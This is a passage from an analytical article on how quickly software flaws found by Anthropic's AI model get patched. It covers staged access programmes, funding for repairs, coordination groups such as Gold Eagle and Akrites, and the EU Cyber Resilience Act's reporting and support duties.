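| Unsupported router | Never | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A longer head start helps most in the middle rows. The browser's users hardly need it, and the router's owners gain only a few more months without attacks using these models. For the server software, getting the fix ready a month sooner protects exactly as many users as keeping the model from attackers for another month.

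Real repairs have often been slower than those in the first two rows. Anthropic knew of 629 patches in November. Even if all of them were for flaws it had reported by 22 May, 61% of the flaws reported by that date would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some of the reports probably didn't need a fix, and Anthropic may not know of every patch, but users still had to install the available patches.

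Anthropic gave access first to the organisations with the widest reach, which tend to be good at shipping updates. Many slower organisations got access later, when less of the head start remained. Ee and Kraprayoon would also choose by reach, or by how much damage an attack would do. Neither rule accounts for how long an organisation takes to repair its systems. If a water company needs nine months for repairs and a browser maker needs one, there is a good case for starting with the water company, even if the browser has more users.

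Admitting more organisations at the start could shorten the head start for everyone if one of them leaks access. Suppose existing members' server software has 900,000 installations and small vendors' software has 100,000. The small vendors currently join too late for any of their installations to be protected in time. If they joined at the start and this cut the head start from seven months to six, about 68,000 of their installations would be protected, but the existing members would have about 91,000 fewer protected installations. If the head start shrank by only half a month, the small vendors would gain about 74,000 protected installations and the existing members would lose about 41,000.

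The result changes if the existing members mostly make browsers that update themselves. They would lose almost nothing if their head start shrank from seven months to six, so adding the small vendors would be clearly worthwhile. The number of new organisations matters less here than whether they can fix anything in the time they get and how much time the software already in the programme still needs.

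### Paying for repairs

The Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic announced on 21 August, offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. It will pay for patching widely used projects, automating repairs so that other projects can copy the method, and redesigning code so that whole classes of attack stop working. Anthropic planned to start with a few large grants and name the first recipients within weeks. It doesn't seem to have named them prominently, and there is no clear public record of patches the fund has produced.

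The Next Web objected to the fund on the grounds that "credits are not maintainers". At the December price of Mythos 5.2, reading a million lines of code costs about $80, so $35 million would pay to read 4,000 programs of that size 100 times each, with some left for the model's answers. Few projects could deal with the results. The third type of grant may do more for the long tail, because a redesign that removes a class of flaws leaves fewer reports to handle.

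Money to pay people is scarcer. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers handle the large number of reports, according to the Atlantic Council. That would pay 100 maintainers $125,000 each for one year. The Atlantic Council wants similar support for other open-source funds, and wants the AI companies to share more data on which kinds of projects respond well to reports. Without that data, funders can't easily tell whether paying a maintainer prevents more attacks than running another scan.

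Some governments also fund software security. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has financed work on open-source components since 2022, including curl and Log4j. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one team is building a simulated hospital to test them. The ARPA-H programme is one of the few aimed at the slow row of the table. Public money can support projects that no company depends on, but governments, like companies, have mostly started with widely used code.

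At least five groups that coordinate repairs appeared between May and July. Two have especially broad aims:

- Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced at the end of June, is meant to help open-source maintainers fix flaws faster.
- Gold Eagle, which the US government launched in July, is meant to become a clearinghouse that receives reports and coordinates patches for open-source software and American critical infrastructure. CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department are expected to take part.

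A clearinghouse could solve Torvalds's problem by merging duplicate reports before they reach the maintainer. It might also identify when a flaw in one library affects 300 products. But in September Poireault still described Gold Eagle's clearinghouse as a future product, and neither effort seems to have published a count of the flaws it has fixed. Neither is designed for software such as a closed-source payroll program from a small foreign vendor.

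Other coalitions mainly serve customers who can pay. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, backed by $5 billion, aims to repair the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Chainguard's Athena has the most concrete results so far, with patches and warnings for its first 50 flaws in old versions. That work is useful, but it covers far fewer flaws than the thousands that Anthropic alone had reported.

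### Legal duties and old products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to small vendors whether or not they have joined an access programme. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and are exempt from fines. Volunteers who publish code without selling it are generally outside the Act.

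Reporting starts only after an attack, so it can't replace a scan. A vendor that doesn't monitor its product may never learn it has anything to report. The duty could still help with the measurement problem, because it covers the obscure products that catalogues such as CISA's tend to miss. If the authorities published totals by product type and vendor size, researchers could see whether attacks on small vendors were rising. The duty is less than three months old, and such totals don't seem to be public yet.

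The Act's main requirements are due to apply from December 2027. Makers will generally have to provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. This should reduce the number of products that lose support early, but it comes too late for the head start that began in April 2026, and it won't restore updates for older products, such as a router from 2015.

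Replacing those products is up to their owners, and few rules require it. CISA has ordered US federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, but the deadline is February 2027, so the results aren't known yet. The order also doesn't apply to clinics or libraries. Helping them buy new equipment may be the best protection available. $35 million would replace 70,000 old firewalls at $500 each, but Anthropic's credits can't be used to buy hardware.
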